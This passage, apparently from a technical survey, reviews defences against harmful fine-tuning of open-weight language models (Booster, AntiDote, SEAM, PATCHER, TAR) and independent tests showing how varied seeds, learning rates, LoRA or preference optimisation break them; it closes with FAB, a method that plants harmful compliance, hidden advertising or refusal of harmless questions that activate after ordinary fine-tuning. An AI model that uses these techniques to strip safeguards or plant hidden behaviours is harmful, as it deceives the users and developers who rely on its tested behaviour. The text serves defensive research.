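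The bracket can be small even when the harmful loss is low. In the one-weight example from the earlier chapters, where the harmful task is solved at θ = −1, the bracket equals α(θ + 1) − α²/2, which gets smaller as θ approaches the harmful solution. Only f keeps the model refusing. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the protected model similarly started with a relatively low harmful loss, which then fell slowly during the attack.

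Booster uses the same first-order approximation as TAR. Each update needs three gradients, and safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54. The main test used Llama-2-7B and LoRA. The attacker's dataset had 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful and the rest from SST2, a task of classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative. After fine-tuning, the model with plain safety training gave unsafe answers to 33.7% of harmful prompts and the Booster model to 8.3%. Both were 93% accurate on SST2. Booster cut the rate of unsafe answers from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B.

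Booster's protection weakened as the attacker used more data. With 2,500 examples, still 10% harmful, the Booster model gave unsafe answers to 50.9% of prompts, compared with 75.3% for plain safety training. The protection also depended on α, the length of the simulated step. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the unsafe rate in the standard test from 8.3% to 72.4%.

When honest users fine-tuned on data with no harmful examples, the Booster model scored 92.9% on film reviews, compared with 81.5% for the model with plain safety training. Huang and colleagues suspect that plain safety training had overfitted, leaving a model that refused even harmless questions.

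### AntiDote: a network that writes the attack

*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. While the language model processes a harmful prompt, the hypernetwork takes the activations of one of the model's layers and produces two small LoRA matrices. The attack adds the product of these matrices to the layer's weights.

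Training alternates between the two networks. While the language model stays fixed, the hypernetwork learns to write updates that make the model prefer a harmful answer y_h to a safe answer y_s. Then the hypernetwork stays fixed and the model learns to prefer the safe answer despite the update, by minimising

−log σ(log π(y_s | x) − log π(y_h | x))

where π gives the probabilities of the model with the harmful update in place, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Two further terms preserve general ability: the usual loss for predicting the next token, and a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The program computes both with the harmful update removed, so that they measure the model that users will actually download.

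Because the hypernetwork is an ordinary differentiable function, the program can compute the exact gradient through the whole attack, without the first-order approximation. But the hypernetwork differs from a real attacker. It generates a new low-rank update for every prompt, whereas someone who fine-tunes the model produces one set of weights that has to work for all prompts, often after thousands of steps and without any restriction on rank. Only experiments can show whether resistance to the hypernetwork carries over to fine-tuning attacks.

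Sanyal and colleagues tried ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on a mixture of one part harmful data to four parts benign. Three of the ten show the range of results, as the share of unsafe answers after the attack:

| Model | Plain safety training | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 28.5% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Aya Expanse-8B | 39.4% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
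| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2% | 33.0% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

AntiDote also did slightly better than plain safety training on benign tasks for nine of the ten models. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy was 92.8% compared with 90.9%. Booster had a slightly lower rate of unsafe answers than AntiDote on Aya, and in a separate experiment its rate was 2.3 points lower when the benign part of the data consisted of school maths problems. Sanyal and colleagues are therefore not quite right that AntiDote consistently has the lowest rate. Booster already achieved most of AntiDote's improvement over plain safety training, at least in these tests.

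### SEAM: making harmful training destructive

Attackers usually want a model that is both willing and able to help them. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to deny them the ability. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign data. A harmful training step of size η changes the benign loss by about

−η g_a · g_b

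If the gradients of the harmful and benign losses point in opposite directions, each step of harmful fine-tuning raises the benign loss. SEAM therefore minimises the cosine of the angle between them. Its objective also includes a term that trains the model to refuse and another that raises the loss on harmful answers. Starting from a higher loss, the attacker needs more fine-tuning to bring it down, which does more damage to the model's benign performance.

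SEAM never runs a simulated attack, but it is closely related to meta-learning. Meta-learning for quick adaptation trains a model so that gradients from the same task point in similar directions, while SEAM makes gradients from two different tasks point in opposing directions. Like meta-learning, this involves second derivatives, which Wang and colleagues estimate by changing the weights very slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

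The main tests of SEAM used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. The table gives averages over 20 runs. General ability is the mean score on four multiple-choice tests, where a score in the mid-twenties is close to guessing.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, no defence | General ability, SEAM |
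|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

Removing the cosine term eliminated the collapse, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause it. Benign fine-tuning worked about as well as before. Accuracy after training went from 94.0% to 94.4% on film reviews and from 18.8% to 17.3% on maths problems.

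### Should collapse count as success?

There is a good case for counting a model's loss of capability as a successful defence. Zloczower and colleagues define a successful attack as one that leaves the model both harmful and capable, so a defence can succeed by preventing either. For example, a model that complies with a request for instructions on making a poison but produces gibberish is of no use to the attacker.

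An attacker who ruins a copy of the model loses one training run, but still has the original file and can try again with a lower learning rate, fewer steps or a different mixture of data. Harsh fine-tuning can also ruin ordinary models. When Hossain and colleagues picked the settings that made Qwen3-8B most harmful, without regard to ability, full-parameter fine-tuning lowered its score by about 41 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. That doesn't make Qwen3-8B tamper-resistant, because gentler settings exist. Collapse is therefore a success only if it happens under every setting that would otherwise give the attacker what they want. The relevant figure is the highest harmfulness among the runs that left general ability intact.

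Wang and colleagues use a rule of this kind. They consider the model compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%, and they report that none of their main attacks achieved this. Two of their other experiments come closer than they acknowledge. In one, they mixed harmful examples into ordinary instructions. With 20% harmful data, SEAM's harmfulness was 9.5%, half a point below the threshold, and its general ability was 50.8%, so the model had not collapsed. In the other, they built the defence from seven categories of harm and attacked with the remaining seven. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness reached 11.7% and general ability was 49.7%, which meets their definition of compromised.

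SEAM still did far better than the undefended model, whose harmfulness was 76.6% and 27.1% in the same two experiments. But self-destruction had barely begun in these runs, so the protection came from the model's resistance to learning harmful answers. An attacker who knew about SEAM could go further and remove the part of each harmful gradient that damages general ability. This is possible whenever the harmful gradient and the gradient for general ability are not exactly opposed. Wang and colleagues list attacks that preserve ability as a question for future work.

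CTRAP, a related defence, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. In an independent test, Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned a CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. At the highest learning rate, its harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its general ability score fell only from 0.57 to 0.50. They did not test SEAM, which works differently, but the result shows that a model trained to self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning may not do so.

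Honest users might also set off collapse by accident. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, its general ability rose slightly, from 50.8% to 52.4%. That is reassuring for most users, but a company that trains a content filter on harmful text would be a harder case.

### PATCHER: a long attack, used many times

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which returns to TAR's approach of simulating real fine-tuning. Its developers, most of them at Tsinghua University, wanted it to resist attackers who train all the weights for thousands of steps. Simulating such an attack before every update would take far too much computation, so they run the simulation occasionally and keep the result.

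Each round has an attack stage and a defence stage. The attack stage copies the current model and fine-tunes all the copy's weights on harmful answers for 300 steps. Subtracting the original weights from the attacked ones gives the attack vector,

δ = θ_attacked − θ

The defence stage then makes 1,000 updates to the original model, minimising

½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ)

where L is the loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The first term trains the model to refuse with the attack vector added to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse without it. The weights θ move throughout this stage while δ stays the same. The program then discards δ, attacks the updated model to get a new vector and repeats the process, for 15 rounds in all.

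PATCHER simulates only 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 updates, or about one for every three updates. It treats the displacement as a constant for a thousand updates in a row, while TAR does so for only one update at a time.

In the one-weight model, suppose that task A, solved at θ = 1, now stands for refusing. One harmful step from θ = 1 leads to 0, so δ = −1, and the defender's best compromise is θ = 1.5. A new attack from there gives δ = −1.25 and moves the optimum to 1.625. Further rounds settle at θ ≈ 1.67. The refusal loss after an attack has fallen from 0.5 to 0.22, but the loss before any attack has risen from zero to 0.22. An exact calculation would stop at θ = 1.4, because it would include the lengthening of the attacker's step as θ increases. As with TAR, a larger network may offer directions that raise the loss less.

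### What the two propositions establish

The PATCHER paper gives two mathematical results in support of long, reusable attacks. Both concern the difference between the gradient the defender uses and the ideal gradient, which would describe exactly how the starting weights affect safety after the real attack. The paper measures this difference as a fraction of the ideal gradient's length. If the fraction is below 1, a small enough update is certain to help.

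Proposition 1 covers the length of the simulated attack. If the real attack lasts T_real steps and the simulated one T_sim steps, which may be fewer but not more, the relative error is at most about

η[M₋T_real + M₊G(T_real − T_sim)]

Here η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ are limits on the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits how large the harmful gradient can be relative to the safe one. The second part of the sum grows with the difference between the two lengths and is zero when they match, which is the argument for simulating long attacks.

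The first part comes from leaving out the Jacobian, and it grows with the length of the real attack no matter how long the simulation is. For the 2,000-step attack and learning rate of 0.00001 in the main experiments, the full formula stays below 1 only if M₋ is less than about 35, even when the simulated attack is equally long. The proof also assumes that the attacker uses the same harmful data as the simulation and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments use AdamW, a variant of Adam. Proposition 1 is therefore a reason to expect longer simulations to help, but it doesn't guarantee that the defence will hold.

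Proposition 2 covers reuse. When the simulated and real attacks have the same length T, using one vector for k updates adds at most about

η²M₋M₊Tk

to the bound. The square of the learning rate appears because two small effects multiply. Over k updates the model moves by an amount proportional to η, and a new attack from the new position would differ from the stored one by only a small fraction of that movement, which is also proportional to η. Since η is tiny, the extra error is small unless the curvature or the number of updates is large.

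The experiments broadly agree with both results. Simulating an attack of 50 steps gave little protection. The defence improved quickly as the simulated attack was lengthened to 300 steps, and more slowly beyond that. Reusing the vector for longer weakened the defence. After a real attack, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, was 8.8% when the defender replaced the vector every 200 updates, 11.0% at 500 and 18.2% at 1,000, the setting used in the main experiments.

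### Results on Qwen2.5-1.5B

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. The developers applied each defence to a version that could follow instructions but had no safety training. They then attacked it with 2,000 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples and 800 school maths problems from GSM8K. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, averaged over five runs, for attacks using harmful examples from three sources. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used other examples from the first source, BeaverTails. Vaccine is an older defence that trains a model to refuse while disturbing its internal activations.

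| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER cut the attack success rate on BeaverTails by two thirds, to 18.2%. On Toxic-DPO the rate was still 71.4%, less than five points better than with plain safety training. Much of the protection therefore seems to depend on the attacker using data similar to the data in the simulation. Attackers can choose from many public datasets, so for open weights the Toxic-DPO result is at least as informative as the BeaverTails result.

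TAR's 91.2% probably reflects how PATCHER's developers adapted it as much as the method itself. TAR did far worse here than plain safety training, whereas Sanyal and colleagues found it better on all ten of their models. PATCHER's developers set TAR to 250 updates to match the training budgets of the other methods, and applied it to a model that did not yet refuse harmful requests. Tamirisa and colleagues had started from a chat model that Meta had already trained for safety. On Llama-3-8B, PATCHER's developers ran out of memory and used the published TAR model instead, which scored 80.8% on AdvBench, better than the 90.7% for plain safety training. Booster's poor result is easier to explain, because Huang and colleagues had designed and tested it with LoRA, whereas this attack changed every weight.

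The choice of judge makes an even bigger difference. PATCHER's developers had four other language models grade the answers from the BeaverTails attack. Depending on the judge, the AdvBench success rate was 19.5% to 31.1% for plain safety training and 14.0% to 21.9% for PATCHER. PATCHER was ahead with every judge, but its advantage shrank from two thirds to less than a third. A student also labelled 650 answers by hand and, depending on the test set, agreed with 74% to 81% of the "harmful" labels given by Qwen3-Max, the original judge. This partly supports Qwen3-Max's grades, but the size of PATCHER's advantage remains uncertain.

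### Attacks outside the simulation

The simulated and real attacks in the main test used the same optimiser, batch size and learning rate (0.00001). PATCHER was also tested against attacks that differed from the simulation, and several succeeded much more often. Averaged over three sets of harmful prompts, the attack success rate against PATCHER was about 21% in the main test, 44.7% with double the learning rate and 64.4% with five times the learning rate. The rates against plain safety training were higher at both of these increased settings, at 57.3% and 79.9%, but an attacker can quickly find a learning rate that weakens PATCHER.

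Changing the attacker's objective removed most or all of PATCHER's advantage. With direct preference optimisation, which here rewards the model for preferring harmful answers to its own refusals, the attack's success rate was 44.6% against PATCHER and 46.8% against plain safety training. With a different setting of the same attack, PATCHER did slightly worse than plain safety training. PATCHER's developers suggest adding attacks with other losses, learning rates and optimisers to the simulation. TAR's developers had patched their method in the same way, and both fixes leave open what an attacker might try next.

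PATCHER made the model harder to jailbreak with prompts alone, an advantage that TAR's refusal model lacked. An attack that searches for a suffix to append to the request succeeded 15.0% of the time against PATCHER, compared with 53.5% against plain safety training.

On larger models, PATCHER was still the best of the methods tested, but the attacker succeeded more often. On Qwen3-4B, the AdvBench success rate after the standard attack was 33.1% with PATCHER, compared with 56.2% with plain safety training. On Llama-3-8B, it was 56.4% compared with 90.7%. Three models from different families can't establish a trend with size, but these results don't suggest that the defence gets stronger as models grow.

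### Does the protected model still learn?

A model that tolerates a large change to its weights might also fail to learn when an honest user trains it. PATCHER's developers tested this using the maths problems in the attack data. After full-parameter fine-tuning, the protected model solved 29.6% of the GSM8K test problems, and they report that it performed about as well as a model with plain safety training across datasets of different sizes. When they replaced the maths problems with Alpaca's everyday instructions, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU after fine-tuning, compared with 35.7% for plain safety training. All these runs included harmful examples, so the results reflect the abilities left in an attacker's model as much as those an honest user would get.

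With LoRA at rank 32 and the standard learning rate, PATCHER scored only 16.6% on maths. Its developers suggest that a model trained to be insensitive to small changes in its weights may need more than a low-rank update to learn a new task. But a model given plain safety training did no better under the same conditions, scoring 16.0%. The table shows maths scores alongside the average attack success rate across the three sets of harmful prompts.

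| Defence | Attack success, learning rate 0.00001 | Maths score | Attack success, learning rate 0.00005 | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0.4% | 8.0% | 62.7% | 2.4% |
| PATCHER | 0.7% | 16.6% | 61.0% | 19.1% |
| Plain safety training | 1.3% | 16.0% | 67.5% | 9.0% |
| Vaccine | 16.5% | 29.1% | 78.7% | 22.1% |

At the lower learning rate, the model that learned the most maths also lost the most safety, and the one that learned the least lost the least. Booster's apparent resistance may therefore arise partly because it impairs learning in general, although Huang and colleagues had found no such impairment on Llama-2-7B. The pattern did not hold at the higher rate, where PATCHER's model learned about twice as much maths as the plain one and complied with slightly fewer harmful requests. At that rate, however, all four models complied with most harmful requests.

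## Independent tests of trained-in resistance

Most of the results in the last two chapters came from teams testing their own defences or their rivals', and they disagreed sharply about TAR. Other teams have since tested TAR and similar defences, three of them mainly to see how well they hold up. These teams agree that an attacker who is free to choose the settings can break TAR, and that TAR reduces the model's ability more than the original tests suggested.

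### Rerunning the original attacks

In their 2025 study of durability, Qi and colleagues tested TAR's biosecurity model and Representation Noising (RepNoise), a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. They downloaded the developers' released models and attacked them only with fine-tuning, the kind of attack that both defences are claimed to resist. They compare testing a defence within its claimed limits to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

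RepNoise's test code always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues began by shuffling the examples and running each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range of their results, so the original report was accurate for the one order it tested. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

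TAR had the same weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed it, had reported that two of their 1,000-step attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions of WMDP to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, all three raised accuracy above 60% at least once, not far below the undefended model's score of roughly 70%. An attacker can easily make repeated attempts. If one run in five succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five tries and 89% in ten.

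The results also depended on the attack software. RepNoise's code trained the attacker's model to predict every token, including the padding that makes all examples equally long, so part of the training went into learning padding. Qi and colleagues switched to Hugging Face's widely used training program and trained the model to predict only the answers. With the same data and settings, the RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also succeeded more reliably with the Hugging Face program.

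TAR still made some attacks harder, and Qi and colleagues examined the training curves to find out why. In the first few steps, the gradients were very large and the attacker's loss rose sharply, probably because these large updates damaged the model. A gentler learning-rate schedule largely removed the spike without extra computation. The loss then fell smoothly towards zero, and biosecurity accuracy recovered in every run.

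This suggests that TAR depends at least partly on making the start of fine-tuning unstable. Consistent with that, Tamirisa and colleagues report that whenever an attack fails to restore the hazardous knowledge, it also leaves the model with poor general knowledge. In those cases TAR behaves much like the self-destructing defences. Honest users could cause this damage by accident, and Tamirisa and colleagues warn them to keep restricted material out of their training data.

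### Why TAR's claim shrank

In an appendix added to their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues explain that they reduced their claim for TAR from thousands of steps to hundreds because of two faults.

One problem was that the data meant to preserve TAR's general abilities contained much of the biology TAR was supposed to suppress. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method.

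The other fault affected the claim more. A seed is a number that fixes the order in which a program shuffles data, and the Hugging Face software had been replacing the team's chosen seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented their examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After the team corrected this, results at 1,000 steps varied with the order, while nearly all 500-step attacks still gave consistent results. The team therefore made 500 steps the standard attack and averaged three runs with different seeds. The experiments behind this smaller claim are better, although an average of three runs can still hide a successful attack.

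### What the benchmark scores concealed

The contaminated data also left the first TAR model able to answer many WMDP questions in chat, which the standard test missed. That test compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and the model scored close to chance on it. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and had GPT-4o and human readers pick out the answers from the full responses. Measured this way, accuracy was above 45%. The retrained model did not have this weakness.

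The retrained model had not lost its knowledge either. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on the retain set, text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, and biosecurity accuracy largely came back. They argue that training on unrelated text cannot restore knowledge a model has truly lost. But the retain set was somewhat related, because Tamirisa and colleagues had drawn it from text selected for its relevance to biology, then removed passages on cellular biology. When they had fine-tuned on economics, at a much lower learning rate, biosecurity accuracy barely rose. The evidence on RepNoise is clearer, because fine-tuning on 100 harmless everyday instructions restored much of its harmful question-answering.

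Qi and colleagues also ran a wider range of tests on TAR's retrained biosecurity model before any attack. They tried two prompt formats and reported whichever result was more favourable.

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
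| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The drop in MMLU score looks tolerable, because the model only has to rank four answer letters. The maths and programming tests require it to write out answers, and it often wrote nonsense. It also often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions such as "What is microbiology?" The last two rows show that it had become more likely to answer harmful requests in general. Qi and colleagues suggest that training it to suppress biology knowledge may have eroded the refusals Meta had built in.

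Given these results, Qi and colleagues advise evaluators to repeat each attack with different seeds, report the worst outcome, and use attack software that many people have already tested. Developers should claim resistance to all fine-tuning only if they can search the full range of settings. Tests of ability and safety should go well beyond the subject of the safeguard. Before calling a method "unlearning", researchers should check whether the knowledge returns under a different prompt format or after training on unrelated data. Qi and colleagues also see value in weaker defences, such as one that prevents only accidental loss of safety, provided that developers state these limits.

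### TamperBench: letting the attacker choose the settings

TamperBench follows some of this advice by searching for the attack settings that do the most damage to each model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including TAR, whose developers had released its weights. Of the nine attacks, two fine-tune the model on harmless data and six on harmful data. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations as it runs, without changing its weights.

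All 21 models failed badly against at least one attack. When attacks were limited to a 10% loss in general ability, each model's highest StrongREJECT score (0 for a refusal, 1 for a full and convincing harmful answer) was above 0.74, and undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full-parameter fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method.

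The ranking of models offers developers little guidance on how to make a model harder to corrupt. Instruction-tuned versions were slightly harder to corrupt than base versions in the Qwen3 family, but slightly easier in the Llama 3 family. Size didn't help either in a smaller experiment, where LoRA training on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

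Of the five defended models, TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for undefended Llama. Eight percentage points of that drop came from answers that ignored the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Vague or unconvincing answers also lower the StrongREJECT score, so part of TAR's apparent safety may be due to reduced ability.

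Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters, using the settings from each original paper. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and three other defences changed the average score under malicious attacks by 0.04 or less. TAR lowered this score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left average scores of 0.70 or more.

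Because some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, the team also ran a LoRA attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist it. Even when the attacker could search for new settings within those limits, Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and the TAR variant cut the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. Such a defence could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company can enforce the limits.

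TamperBench measured only refusals, however, and TAR's best results had been for restricting hazardous knowledge, which the next two studies test.

### TamperTest: scoring the whole attack

Most tests measure a model before and after an attack. A safeguard that holds for 400 steps and one that gives way after 50 can then look identical, although the first gives an attacker much more work. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, measure the model throughout fine-tuning and multiply two scores at each step t:

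TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this curve from the start of the attack to the last step T:

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

The published scores lie between 0 and 1, which implies that the area is divided by the length of the attack. Suppose a model starts with scores of 0.75 for safety and 0.6 for capability, and the attack lowers safety to 0.3 without affecting capability. If the drop comes at step 400 of 500, the model scores about 0.40. If it comes at step 50, the model scores about 0.21. Multiplying safety by capability at each step, instead of averaging each over the attack first, prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and capable at another.

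Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models after 500-step attacks, measuring every 100 steps. TAR came last with a score of 0.145 (their text gives 0.161), compared with 0.316 for undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TAR's average safety over the attack was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144.

Guessing among four options would give a safety score of about 0.75. TAR was wrong 91.7% of the time, probably because it often failed to name any option. Inspect, the software behind TamperTest, reads the chosen option from the model's written answer, and TAR's output was often garbled. Its hazardous knowledge may therefore have been more accessible than the safety score suggests. TAR's overall score was also lower than the roughly 0.19 a model would get by guessing every answer.

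The measure is also unreliable for comparing different models. If a model is equally accurate on hazardous and general questions, with accuracy a, it scores a(1 − a), which is highest when a is 50%. A mediocre model can therefore outrank a good one without having a better safeguard. The fairest comparisons are between versions of the same model, where the differences were mostly small. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its internal activations, scored 0.321, only 0.005 above the undefended Llama, and each test had just 100 questions.

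### How many steps recovery takes

Recovery time is easier to interpret. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, which also presents their own defence, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted the training steps needed to bring biosecurity accuracy on WMDP above 60% at five learning rates. The table gives averages over three runs for TAR, the undefended model and two unlearning methods that do not simulate attacks, RMU and GradDiff. GradDiff raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it low on other text.

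| Learning rate | Undefended Llama | RMU | GradDiff | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | not within 510 | not within 510 | not within 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 40 | 223 | 126 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 33 | 90 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 23 | 50 | 66 |

At the four higher learning rates, the attacker needed roughly three to seven times as many steps against TAR as against the undefended model, but the delay never lasted longer than about 130 steps. At the smallest rate, TAR resisted the attack for the whole run, with accuracy still at 30.7%, compared with 55.8% for RMU and 44.4% for GradDiff. That result helps the defender only if the attacker trains that slowly.

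GradDiff weakens the case for meta-learning because it did about as well as TAR at most of these rates without simulating any attacks. Its results varied more, and the figure of 223 is particularly unreliable because the spread between runs was larger than the average and at least one run never reached 60%. TAR did clearly better at both ends of the range, but the comparison gives little sign that 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning produced much more delay than an ordinary unlearning method.

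The undefended model began at 48.2%, well below the 70.5% that Tamirisa and colleagues measured on a closely related Llama model, so the two teams evidently ran the test differently. Some of the early improvement may come from learning how to answer the questions rather than relearning biology. This would affect all the methods, so the ratios are more trustworthy than the step counts.

### Resistance near the training sample

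Most of these failures have the same general cause. Write a(θ) for the weights that result when an attacker applies attack a to the released weights θ. TAR trains the model to lower the average harm over the attacks it simulates:

average of harm(a(θ)) over the simulated attacks

A determined attacker looks for the attack that does the most harm among all those they can afford:

maximum of harm(a(θ)) over all affordable attacks

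Lowering the average harm across simulated attacks does not limit the harm from the worst attack. The training makes the model safe at the points in weight space that the simulated attacks reach, and perhaps near them, but a different optimiser, schedule or kind of update can move the weights elsewhere.

Tests of TAR show that it resists attacks less well the more they differ from those used in training. In the first version, the test attacks used data orders from training, and TAR seemed to hold for thousands of steps. When only the data order was new, it sometimes failed within 1,000 steps. A new learning-rate schedule consistently broke it, and LoRA largely did too. SOPHON and PATCHER had already shown the same sensitivity to the attacker's optimiser and learning rate. Qi and colleagues point out that this has happened many times in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed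 to fool a network. Leading conferences published defences, and slightly adapted attacks then broke them.

More recent work suggests that the problem is widespread. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple, well-known strategies defeat such defences. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning are also brittle under tampering that takes fewer resources and involves no training.

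Tamirisa and colleagues accept that TAR is sensitive to the choice of simulated attacks, but they argue that developers can fix weaknesses as they find them. Their main evidence is an attack that mixes harmless and hazardous text. TAR resisted this attack far better after they added a short version of it to the simulations. They propose measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks that a safeguard withstands, and they conclude that the problem is tractable.

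They are right that progress is measurable. By Rosati and colleagues' count, TAR made the attacker do several times as much work, but any such count depends on who chooses the attacks. The evidence for patching is also incomplete. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that simulating LoRA attacks would close the gap in LoRA resistance, but every simulated attack in the final version still adjusts the full set of weights, and the safeguard's resistance to LoRA still varies.

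## A model trained to turn harmful when its user fine-tunes it

The defences in the last three chapters assume an honest publisher and a user who may be hostile. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the publisher is hostile instead, called Finetuning-activated Adversarial Behaviors (FAB). The attacker plants a behaviour in an open-weight model in a way that lets the model pass safety tests, then releases it. The behaviour appears when a user fine-tunes the model on ordinary data, such as maths problems. The attacker doesn't need to know what data the user will choose and has nothing more to do after the release.

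### TAR's method with the opposite goal

FAB trains a model to behave normally when released but show unwanted behaviour after a user fine-tunes it. To keep the released model's behaviour normal, the training keeps its outputs close to those of a clean model. The training also simulates fine-tuning on harmless data and rewards the unwanted behaviour when it appears afterwards. Because the user's fine-tuning may differ from the simulation, the training also rewards that behaviour after random changes to the weights.

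The first two aims have counterparts in TAR, which also uses the first-order approximation. TAR trains the model to be safe both before and after simulated training on harmful data. FAB trains it to be safe before simulated training on harmless data, but harmful afterwards. The same procedure can therefore produce a safeguard or a hidden fault, depending on which behaviour the loss rewards after the simulated training.

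### Results after harmless fine-tuning

Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours in separate models: complying with harmful requests, inserting the word "McDonald" into answers as an advertisement, and refusing harmless questions. They then fine-tuned each model for 2,000 steps on ordinary datasets. The table shows the share of harmful requests that two small Llama models answered.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca (everyday instructions) | After programming | After maths | After medical questions |
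|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 13.9% | 10.6% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, altered | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, altered | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |

Harmless fine-tuning often weakens ordinary models' refusals too, so the altered models need to be compared with them. Fine-tuning on maths raised the ordinary 3B model's compliance with harmful requests to 24.2%, and the altered model's to 94.7%. Before fine-tuning, the altered model had answered slightly fewer harmful requests than the ordinary one.

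The advertising results varied much more. An altered version of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, inserted the advertisement in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. Training on maths raised this to 65.3%, but training on Alpaca raised it only to 0.6%. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that Alpaca's normal answers train the model to leave out the advertisement where it would otherwise appear. Training on maths problems has much less effect on how the model answers everyday questions.

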